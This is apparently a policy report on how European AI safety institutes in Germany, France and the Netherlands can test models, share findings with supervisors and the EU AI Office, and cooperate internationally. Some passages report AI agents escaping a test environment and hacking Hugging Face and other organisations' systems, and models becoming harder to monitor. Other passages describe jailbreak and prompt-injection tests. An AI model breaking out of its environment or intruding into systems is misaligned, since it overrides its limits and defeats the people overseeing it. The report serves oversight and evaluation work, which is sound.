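Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create the institute, known as DE-AISI. It started work in Berlin on 31 August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). In its first phase it is a "virtual" institute that draws on the BSI for security and the Bundesnetzagentur for safety. *Security* here mainly means protection against attacks, and *safety* means keeping models from becoming dangerous themselves. The digital and interior ministries share responsibility for the institute, according to *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026).

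The BSI has said that DE-AISI will not carry out regulation or market surveillance. For now, the institute is separate from supervision in its mandate but not in its organisation. The agency's supervisory role could also grow, because the federal states may delegate their own AI supervision to it (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The more it supervises, the more developers will want to know what its staff in the institute are allowed to tell their colleagues.

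The government plans to expand DE-AISI's range of subjects and its capacity in a second phase. On 27 October, the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the government had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding. This uncertainty can discourage developers. Pralle and colleagues argue that before granting access, developers need to know whether the institute's remit might later expand into regulation.

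France announced its institute, INESIA, in January 2025. It links four existing bodies without creating a new legal entity, as Wählisch describes. The members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the metrology and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government data science unit that supports regulators of digital services. None of them is the consumer protection directorate that will coordinate AI supervision under the French bill. France can therefore combine the members' skills without first setting up a new organisation, and each member keeps its own staff and tasks.

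The boundary between INESIA and supervision is less clear than its list of members suggests. Under the French plan for supervision, PEReN and ANSSI would provide technical support to the authorities that enforce the AI Act, so the same experts could work on both testing and enforcement. LNE also tests and certifies products for paying customers. A developer that shares a model with INESIA needs to know which members will see it and what else those members do. A written agreement among the four members could settle this without a new institution.

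The Netherlands has no testing institute yet. On 31 August, Aerdts told parliament that several ministries were studying how to set up an independent one, on the British model, and that she expected an advisory report in September. The cabinet would then decide the institute's tasks and powers, taking account of organisations that already advise on AI and cybersecurity. On 17 September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he wanted an institute, preferably set up with countries such as France, the United Kingdom and Germany, according to ANP's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026).

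The Dutch cabinet's general plan for AI, *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026), followed on 6 November and did not take that decision. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the cabinet was still exploring whether to create an institute and now expected the advisory report in December. The plan's only funding figure was €120 million, which the cabinet had already set aside in September for Dutch participation in an EU-wide AI project. *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (IO+, 2026) also assigns this sum to the European project, from 2027. The plan therefore neither establishes the testing institute nor gives it a budget. The institute's powers are also undecided, so the Dutch can still settle its relationship with the supervisors before hiring anyone.

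### A state-owned company as the legal form

Pralle et al. and Bitkom both propose making DE-AISI a GmbH (a German limited liability company) owned entirely by the federal government. Lawyers call this formal privatisation, because the state keeps the task and changes only the organisation that carries it out. The model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which has been a state-owned company with its own statute since 2023.

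The main advantages are in hiring and spending. Bodies that depend on federal funding normally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. The SPRIND statute lets the company itself make exceptions when compelling reasons require them. It also gives SPRIND more freedom over 30% of its annual federal allocation, which it can carry into the next year or move between approved purposes. That would suit an institute whose plans change when a developer releases an unexpected model late in the budget year.

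However, a GmbH gets these freedoms only if parliament grants them by law, as it did for SPRIND. Bitkom proposes that the cabinet set up the company quickly and that a statute then add the pay exemption and, later, access to classified information. Pralle and colleagues consider it an open question whether a body under public law could get similar freedoms.

A company is also not independent of its owner. As sole shareholder, the federal government would appoint the director, could give instructions and would have extensive rights to information. Bitkom wants the institute to be under the digital ministry, which also introduced the law on AI supervision in parliament. A ministry official could in principle request a developer's test results from the institute and discuss them with the supervisor. To prevent this, the company's articles or its statute would have to bar the owner from directing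 individual tests and demanding their files. The owner could still set the budget and the general programme.

### What the institute may pass on

Pralle and colleagues suggest limiting cooperation between DE-AISI and its two parent authorities to sharing general findings that do not identify a developer. The institute could tell the Bundesnetzagentur that recent models give dangerous advice more often in German than in English, without naming the worst model. This protects developers only partly, because so few companies build frontier models that a well-informed official may guess which model it was, especially if the report comes out a week before a release.

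The institute cannot solve the problem by promising that the supervisor will ignore what it learns, because Article 79 may oblige the supervisor to open an evaluation. Confidential information therefore has to stop before it reaches the supervisor. In the German institute, the person who sees it may already work for one. Until DE-AISI has its own staff, it needs at least these internal rules:

- Its testers have their own managers, computers and files.
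- They do not work on enforcement cases against companies whose secrets they have seen, and after leaving the institute they wait for a fixed period before doing so.
- The institute records every transfer of information to another authority, so that an auditor can check it.

Showing a fault to the institute should not give a developer immunity. If a customer later complains about that fault, the supervisor must be free to investigate using its own powers. Otherwise a company could protect itself from investigation by disclosing its faults to the institute first.

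There should be an exception for serious danger, and the institute should agree its terms with the developer before the test. Suppose testers discover that an unreleased model can take over a type of control computer used in many waterworks. The waterworks need to know about the flaw in their equipment, but not which model exploited it. The BSI could warn them, and the manufacturer could start fixing the flaw. The developer needs the full record of the test to strengthen the model's safeguards. The AI Office would need the model's name to decide whether to act.

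A workable rule would name the findings that the institute must report, such as a credible danger to life or to essential services, and set a deadline in hours or days. The head of the institute should decide whether a finding meets the threshold, because a minister might have diplomatic or industrial reasons to wait. The institute should tell the developer at the same time as the authorities, unless that would increase the danger. A vague threshold such as "significant concerns" would worry developers and still leave the institute unsure when it had to report.

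If a fault falls below the threshold, the institute could give the developer time to correct it and then check the result. If the developer did nothing, the institute could publish what the agreement allows or tell the supervisor which public test would reveal the fault. The supervisor could then run that test on the released product without receiving anything confidential.

### Confidentiality, publication and naming products

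A non-regulatory institute may well fall outside Article 78's duty to protect trade secrets, because it does not apply the AI Act. It therefore needs confidentiality duties in its own statute or in contracts with developers. If it also does technical work for a supervisor, Article 78 will cover that work, and the institute should keep those files apart from its research. German freedom of information law releases business secrets only with the company's consent, which should reassure developers who ask whether a journalist could obtain their documents.

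Developers must not be able to use confidentiality to block a public institute's results. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. A public institute should insist on terms at least as strong as METR's, since taxpayers pay for its work and the companies do not choose its staff. It could reasonably agree to remove attack instructions or to wait until the developer repairs a flaw, as long as the delay has a fixed limit. It should also reserve the right to publish its own summary whenever a developer cites its test.

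The institute needs the same freedom from its own government. Bitkom envisages most reports going to ministries and the National Security Council. The German government has promised to share findings more widely, including through a structured transfer of security-relevant findings to business and civil society, but has not said who decides what to release. To protect the institute from political pressure, Wählisch recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. Where results must stay secret, he suggests publishing aggregated figures and anonymised case studies.

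An institute that ranks a product last can expect a legal challenge from the vendor, but German courts have given product testers considerable freedom. In 1975, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Stiftung Warentest, the consumer-testing foundation that the German state set up in 1964. The court accepted critical ratings provided that the test was neutral, competent and aimed at accuracy, and that the conclusions were defensible. Testers do not have to prove that their method was the only possible one.

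Unlike a foundation, a public authority cannot rely on freedom of expression. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2002 that the government had been allowed to name wines containing the toxic chemical diethylene glycol, but it required such information to be accurate, objective and within the authority's remit. DE-AISI so far rests on a decision of the National Security Council, so a statute explicitly tasking it with publishing comparisons by name would give it a firmer legal basis. A GmbH would in principle limit the federal budget's exposure to damages claims. In France, INESIA is not a legal entity, so its four members should agree before publication which of them would have to answer in court.

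## Working with the AI Office and other European institutes

A national institute can usually report a fault in a CV-ranking tool to a supervisor in its own country, but not a fault in a general-purpose model. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for these models, and the Commission does so through the AI Office.

### What a national body may still do with a model

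Article 88 leaves national institutes free to test models, because testing is neither supervision nor enforcement. An institute may test a general-purpose model for research, publish the results, advise its government and send its evidence to Brussels, all without asking the AI Office. But it cannot use the Act to demand a developer's documents or order a change. For example, it can publish a finding that a model's safeguards fail on a third of dangerous requests, but any claim that the developer has therefore breached Article 55, which sets the duties on systemic risk, is an opinion with no legal effect.

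Ministries in the institute's country can also stop using the model or warn hospitals about it, and authorities that enforce other laws keep their powers. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month. Article 88 would not prevent a similar order today, because it covers only the AI Act's rules for models.

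### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had three main powers: it can demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Under Article 91 it can ask a developer for the documents the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, in which every member state has a representative. It may do this if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk in one of the most capable models. It can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An expert from a national institute could then test a model with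 compulsory access that the institute could never get for itself. But the expert would be working for the enforcer, which might make the developer less willing to give the institute voluntary access later.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk at Union level. The developer may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. A developer that refuses to provide information or access, or to take a requested measure, risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

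### How the AI Office has used its powers

Before August, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill, as national institutes do. The Decoder reported that OpenAI approached the Commission voluntarily, while talks with Anthropic about Mythos moved more slowly and took four or five meetings. IAPP quoted a Commission spokesman as promising to secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its new powers began.

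The powers took effect just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Euronext reported that EU officials said both developers had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public.

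On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

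In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

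Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that OpenAI has described the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack as an internal research model that it never released. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly address this argument. They count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and developers must manage systemic risk throughout that life. This reply works for a model that later goes on sale but is much weaker for one that never does.

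The Commission sent both companies further questions in November. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the developers had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

There is no public sign that the AI Office has evaluated a model under Article 92 or requested a measure under Article 93. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, fines and removal from the market follow the information requests where necessary. They also want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about such things as computing use and test results. National institutes could do part of that verification.

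The AI Office has few people for model testing. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* earlier described vacant senior posts and salaries far below those at frontier companies. Mätzler notes that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

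### What the Omnibus moved to Brussels

The Omnibus gave the same staff more to supervise. Article 75 already let the AI Office supervise a system whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Omnibus widened that power and made it exclusive in most areas.

National bodies will therefore have to send more of their findings to Brussels. Suppose the Dutch data protection authority repeats its test of chatbots as voting aids and finds a breach of the Act. The AI Office would have to handle the best-known chatbots, while a Dutch supervisor would handle a voting aid that a Dutch company had built on someone else's model. Two products with the same fault could go to different authorities, which might reach different conclusions.

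The AI Office may also run its own regulatory sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. According to the recitals in the Omnibus text circulated by the Council of the European Union, the rules should clearly define the scope of this sandbox so that it does not overlap with the national sandboxes.

### The channels between national bodies and the EU

| Channel | Who can use it | What it offers | State in December 2026 |
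|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board (Articles 65 and 66) | Member states' representatives | Exchange of experience and advice to the Commission | Working |
| Alerts (Article 90) | The scientific panel | A formal warning to the AI Office about a model | Panel in place, no alert made public |
| Access to experts (Article 69) | Member states, for enforcement | Help from the panel's experts, possibly for a fee | Panel in place, no public example |
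| Help with models (Article 75) | Market surveillance authorities investigating a high-risk system | Information that the AI Office obtains from the developer | Little use before December 2027 |
| Request for action (Article 88) | Market surveillance authorities | Use of the Commission's powers over a model | Available, no public example |
| Union AI testing support structures (Article 84) | Market surveillance authorities, the Board and the Commission | Tests and independent technical advice | No designation made public |

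A testing institute cannot use any of these channels directly. It has to find a supervisor, a government representative or a panel member willing to take up its findings.

The Board is the easiest to reach, because an institute can brief its own country's representative. At its tenth meeting, on 18 November, member states compared their experiences of market surveillance and banned practices, according to Uuk. The Board expects to meet next in early March, so it suits general findings better than urgent ones.

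The Commission selects the independent experts who sit on the scientific panel. The panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or is capable enough to fall under the rules on systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the reasons. The Commission then informs the Board and decides whether to use its powers. The experts may not take instructions from anyone, so a government cannot order an alert. An institute can still send the experts its data, and the experts can ask the Commission to demand more information from the developer.

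Member states may call on the same experts only to support enforcement. The Bundesnetzagentur could ask them to help examine a high-risk system, but Germany's testing institute presumably couldn't ask them to help with a research project. Supervisors can use the channel for information about models only when they cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system without that information. They will have hardly any such investigations until the high-risk requirements start to apply in December 2027.

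Article 84 could give a national laboratory a formal EU role. The Commission must designate one or more testing support structures for AI, which would test products for supervisors and develop new methods. For other products, the EU's 2019 regulation allows the Commission to choose a member state's public laboratory. The French metrology laboratory LNE would be an obvious candidate, since it already tests and certifies products. Because this work would serve product supervision, LNE would have to keep it separate from its work for the French testing institute.

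### External evaluators and teams inside companies

An institute's results can also reach the AI Office through the developer. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to use qualified independent evaluators for the most capable models. They must also send the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both duties. If a national institute did the evaluation, the AI Office would see the results without a supervisor having to ask for them.

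The AI Office is working out which evaluators should count as qualified and independent. In July it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. In October it published a report on the discussion, together with the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the field they test, have the technical skills and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A state institute should do well on independence, unless it relies on the developer for free computing or staff. A new institute may score poorly on experience, which would be a reason to start by testing jointly with established evaluators.

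The European AI Office has also invited experts to register for a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to such arrangements in the autumn, but chose the evaluators themselves.

In October, Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. The team would take part while a company was still developing and testing a model, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) reports that the Hungarian technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, defended the idea in Brussels on 1 December. He argued that developers' voluntary commitments were not enough and that Europe would achieve more by acting together.

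The AI Act probably provides no basis for such a team. Under Article 93 the Commission can keep a model off the market, but it cannot stop a company from developing one, and the research exemption suggests the Act was not meant to give it that power. The EU could change the law to make the team's access a condition of selling in Europe, but a developer could avoid the condition by keeping a model for internal use. An EU official would also have little power inside a laboratory in California without American cooperation. The proposal would also increase the demand for skilled testers, whom national institutes already struggle to hire.

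### Testing in the EU's cybersecurity plan

In its July action plan, the European Commission notes that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. To change this, it will fund an EU evaluation capacity, due in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity and build on the expertise emerging in member states. The new capacity will assess what models can do and whether developers' safeguards work, and give early warning of risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology.

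The new body will be closer to supervision than Germany intends its own institute to be, because it will support the AI Office's regulatory work and help developers meet the Act's requirements. But the new body will not carry out conformity assessments or rule on compliance. The plan does not settle whether a national institute could run it, alone or with others.

The EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are to set up a separate secure testing platform by the end of 2026. It will help public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure test how well AI performs defensive tasks, such as finding and repairing software flaws. It is not meant for checking whether models comply with the Act. Participants arrange their own access to a model, pay their own costs and use their own tools and methods, and ENISA combines the results. These may help a water company choose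 a tool, but they will not be comparable unless the participants also agree on tasks and conditions.

The plan also provides for guidance by the end of 2026 on how European organisations, including national authorities, can get access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The guidance should cover what to do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access, as happened with Anthropic's models in June. It will create no new duties for developers, so a national institute will still have to negotiate access with them.

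### Cooperation among national institutes

Member states' own institutes have hardly begun to work together, mainly because there are so few of them. France has its network of four bodies, Germany's institute opened only in August, and the Dutch cabinet has not yet decided whether to create one. There appears to be no public agreement among EU institutes to share tests or access to models. The Dutch prime minister wants to set up an institute with countries such as France and Germany, which suggests that some governments would prefer to cooperate from the start.

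Since 2023, groups of organisations from several countries have run EU-funded facilities where companies can test AI products for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities before sale. The facilities do not publish comparisons of competing products, but their partners have had to agree on how to share equipment and work across borders, which gives national public testing some experience to build on.

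National institutes would do well to begin by comparing how chatbots perform in different languages. The German, French and Dutch institutes could agree on one method for checking whether chatbots give correct advice on consumer law. Each would then write 400 questions in its own language, based on its own country's law, and all three would test the same ten chatbots in the same week. They could see whether a chatbot did badly in all three languages or only in Dutch, which no institute could learn from its own results alone.

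For tests of dangerous abilities, it makes more sense for the institutes to divide the subjects. The German institute could use the BSI's expertise in cybersecurity, and LNE could work on how to measure results reliably. A developer would also receive one joint request for access instead of three. But a developer that trusts the German institute has not agreed to share its model with the French one, and national secrecy rules may prevent the institutes from exchanging details. The institutes would need to include the right to share results in their access agreements before a test, because a developer has little reason to grant it after a bad result.

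### From a German test to the AI Office

Suppose the German institute tests whether a popular model will help with cyberattacks. It writes 500 requests in English and has native speakers write equivalent ones in German. The model helps with 30 of the English requests (6%) and 170 of the German ones (34%), a gap far too large to be chance. Because the institute used only the public version, no confidentiality agreement prevents it from sharing the results.

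The finding could stall as soon as the institute sends it. The institute is not a market surveillance authority, so it cannot make a request under Article 88. The Bundesnetzagentur could, but only if the request is necessary and proportionate for its own tasks, and it may have no case that involves the model. Mätzler reports that the AI Office now has a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. A complaint would put the finding on record but would not oblige the AI Office to investigate.

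The institute could also turn to the scientific panel. The Commission named cyber offence as a systemic risk when enforcement began, according to Fortune (2026), but the panel would still have to decide whether a weakness in one language is a risk at Union level. It probably is, since anyone in the world can type a request in German, but the institute should make that argument itself.

It would also help to show that the answers were dangerous and not merely improper. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission after its agents took over a German wiki, for example, but nobody has shown any measurable harm. The Next Web notes that it is unclear when a developer must report unintended behaviour that has had no concrete consequence. A laboratory finding has the same weakness, because the institute deliberately prevents the harm it warns about.

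If the AI Office does ask the developer for information, it may receive test results that do not match the institute's. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the company counted refusals as successes. If a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 40 and refuses 20, a developer using that method reports 60%, while an institute that counts only solved tasks reports 40%. Both methods are defensible, but the AI Office can compare the results only if it gets the full breakdown. The institute should send its test prompts, the model's answers and the marking rules along with the scores.

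The AI Office could consult the Board and then settle the matter with its own evaluation. By then the developer may have updated the model, and the original 34% would apply to a version no longer on sale. The AI Office also has no general duty to tell the institute what it found, and some of what it learns will be confidential.

The institute can avoid some of the delay by sending the failed requests to the developer and the AI Office at the same time and repeating the test a month later with some new requests. If the German figure has fallen to 6%, the developer has probably fixed the fault, whether or not the AI Office opened a case. If it is still 34%, the AI Office has evidence about the version people are using and knows that the developer had a month to act.

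## Working with institutes outside the EU

The most experienced testing institutes are outside the EU. Pralle and colleagues warn that until Germany's own institute has built up its capacity, the country will depend heavily on what partners abroad are willing to share. A Dutch institute would start from the same position.

### What the partners can offer

The British institute, AISI, has about £66 million a year, priority access to computing power and a better pay scale than the rest of the civil service. It concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. A European partner can learn from staff who have tested many advanced models, but should expect less help with CV-ranking tools. AISI also can't promise a partner access to models. Pralle and colleagues cite recent reports that even AISI can struggle to get access before release.

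The American centre was renamed CAISI in 2025, when, according to Wählisch, the Trump administration revised its mission to give more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Its predecessor had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI publishes draft guidance on automated testing, which other institutes use. In February 2026, it said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions. European institutes can use its methods freely, but should check its comparisons of American and foreign models before relying on them.

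Singapore's institute has led much of the joint work on languages. It runs tests using Moonshot, a free software toolkit. According to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the institute also brought together participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to look for data leaks in AI apps in English and regional languages. South Korea's institute builds realistic test environments for agents. Japan's has translated a set of sensitive questions into ten languages, and Canada's supplies speakers of Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

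### The international network

These six institutes belong to a network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and the Netherlands are not members in their own right, though Germany intends its institute to join.

The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator for 2026. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a closer focus on the science of testing. Governments that disagree about which AI risks matter most can probably cooperate more easily on that science.

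In the network's February 2026 statement, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agree that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, publish enough for others to repeat it, check the records for faults and report how uncertain the results are. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures, and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand.

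The members left five questions open:

- whether a test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm
- what to test first when money and staff are short
- how much to publish when details could help an attacker
- how flexible a common report template should be
- how to test a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it

The last question matters most to national supervisors in the EU, who mainly deal with complete systems.

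In July 2026 the network completed its first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators always score answers the same way, but lets them adapt the prompts to each model when measuring the most it can do. The guide does not cover agents or attempts to get round safeguards. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members have also published papers on the open questions. Canada's institute argues for being open about purpose and method but withholding dangerous data sets and working jailbreaks. France's institute recommends choosing tests by the decision they will inform and starting with quick ones. Singapore's institute discusses how to test whole systems.

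### What changed when several countries ran the same test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in the first joint exercise in autumn 2024. The American institute measured a score of 96.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, the British institute 94.8% and the Singaporean institute 89.9%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the difference to limits on answer length and to how the software extracted the final answer from the text. After the teams compared code and logs, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

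On a reading test, the model scored 82.7 in the American team's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British team's. The teams' explanation was that the Americans had spent more time on the instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step. The gap could not simply be corrected, because each score is right for the instructions used.

The second exercise, in early 2025, compared safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on translated prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking. Native speakers at the other institutes then judged the answers. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but some differences were larger than the averages suggest.

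Japan ran its own test with 251 prompts that tried to trick the models into breaking their instructions, for example by revealing a password. The prompts worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and on the other 33% and 23% of the time. In French, the average gap with English was only about one point. Both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French on the same kind of trick, but 6 to 8 points better on questions about private information. The gap on private information means little because that set had only 36 questions, so the difference amounts to two or three answers.

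The people and programs judging the answers also differed. When one model answered 400 prompts in Japanese, human judges found 81 answers unacceptable, but the automated marker had accepted 40 of those 81. An English and a French answer about disabling copyright protection had similar content, but only the French judge thought the answer was detailed enough to be harmful. Canada's team judged Cantonese answers under Canadian law, so some of the prompts no longer described any misuse.

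The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. The part led by Singapore tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. An agent passed if, for instance, it refused to obtain a fake passport or ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other.

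On sensitive information, the weaker model seemed 8 points safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that it was merely less capable in Farsi, because it often failed to carry out the harmful instructions. They expect it to become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improves. The French institute's version of the test would help here, because its automated marker also recorded whether the agent's tools had failed.

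In the cybersecurity part, AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks. Changing the agents' instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Technical faults were a bigger concern. On the easier of the two task sets, a keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file the agent needed, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail.

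In June 2026, South Korea and Singapore published a test of whether two institutes would independently reach the same result. They agreed on 12 office tasks, such as preparing a new employee's handover, and on how to mark them, but each built its own software environment. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) ran three agents ten times on every task in both environments. The table shows the results for the six tasks that Singapore wrote.

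| Agent | Task fully correct, Singapore | Task fully correct, South Korea | Data handled fully safely, Singapore | Data handled fully safely, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| B | 58% | 35% | 100% | 98% |
| C | 50% | 43% | 55% | 47% |

Of the agents tested, Agent B completed the most tasks correctly in Singapore's environment and the fewest in South Korea's. The 23-point gap between its two scores is unlikely to be due to chance, since with 60 runs in each environment the standard error is about 9 points. The safety results varied much less between environments, and B was clearly the safest agent in both. A government could rely on this test to choose the agent that leaks least, but not to choose the one that completes the most tasks correctly.

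Taking part in a joint test does not necessarily prepare an institute to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) finds that in each of the network's three exercises, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from judging answers to writing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of three members to run the cyber tests, but Adan and colleagues class it as carrying out tests that others designed. A new Dutch or German institute should therefore ask to help both design and run the next exercise.

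### Four kinds of cooperation

| What institutes share | What it needs | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and software | Published code, clear instructions and someone to maintain them | Common; AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are free |
| Parallel tests | The same model version, agreed scoring, native speakers and computing power at each institute | Three network exercises and one by South Korea and Singapore |
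| Results | A common way of reporting and, for confidential tests, the developer's permission | Easy for published results; no agreed report template |
| Access to unreleased models | The developer's consent for every institute, secure computers, vetted staff and a plan for serious findings | Rare |

Sharing software is the easiest way to start. South Korea built its environment for the agent test on Inspect, so it did not have to write everything from scratch. But institutes using the same software can still get different results, as the first joint exercise showed, so they still need to compare settings and logs.

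An open-weight model is the simplest choice for a parallel test because every institute can download the same version. With a closed model, the institutes have to coordinate their test dates, or they may mistake the effect of an update for a difference between countries.

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Both institutes already had working relationships with the two companies, and a new European institute would first have to build its own.

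In the meantime, a new institute could ask a partner to run its tests. The German institute might give AISI 500 dangerous requests in German, and AISI could run them on a model it was already testing. If the developer agreed, AISI would send back only the number of failures. The German institute would learn whether the safeguards worked in German without having access to the model. It would have to trust AISI's settings and marking, so both institutes should first run the same requests on an open model and compare their results.

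### What partners may not pass on

AISI would need a developer's permission to pass confidential findings to the German institute, and the developer might refuse because it fears the findings would reach the AI Office. The AI Office also holds the EU's seat in the network, so other members have reason to be careful about what they discuss there. The joint tests avoided most of this problem by using mainly open models.

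Classified information is even harder to share. A government that receives it from an ally normally needs the ally's consent before passing it to anyone else. If AISI told the German institute in confidence that a model could disable a type of power station, Germany might be unable to tell the Netherlands or the AI Office. The institutes can agree in advance on a short unclassified warning for such cases.

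EU law limits what EU bodies can share with institutes outside the EU. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities with which they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. AISI is not a regulator, so this provision does not clearly cover it. The AI Office might therefore be unable to share a developer's confidential documents with AISI, even if both were investigating the same fault. A national testing institute can share its own research more freely, as long as its contracts and national law allow it.

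Data protection law also applies if the test records contain personal data, such as real customer conversations. South Korea and Singapore avoided this by inventing the people and companies in their tasks.

### The June 2026 withdrawal and dependence on partners

A foreign government can also cut off access to the models themselves, as the United States did in June with its export-control decision on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In August, in response to questions from Dutch members of parliament, Aerdts confirmed that users had lost access because of a purely American decision, with no European say or right of appeal.

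She expected only limited effects on Dutch business, because the restrictions had ended and companies still had enough good alternatives. She said a similar decision could do more damage in future. No European model was comparable to the two that Anthropic had withdrawn.

The members also asked about cybersecurity, because selected organisations had been using Mythos to find flaws in their software. Aerdts answered that other models could find such flaws too and that access to the most advanced ones was often unnecessary. But in the longer run, companies without such access might become less able to find and repair flaws themselves. The government advises caution about relying on a non-European model for this work. Organisations covered by the Dutch cybersecurity law that took effect on 15 August must make their own plans for the loss of such a model.

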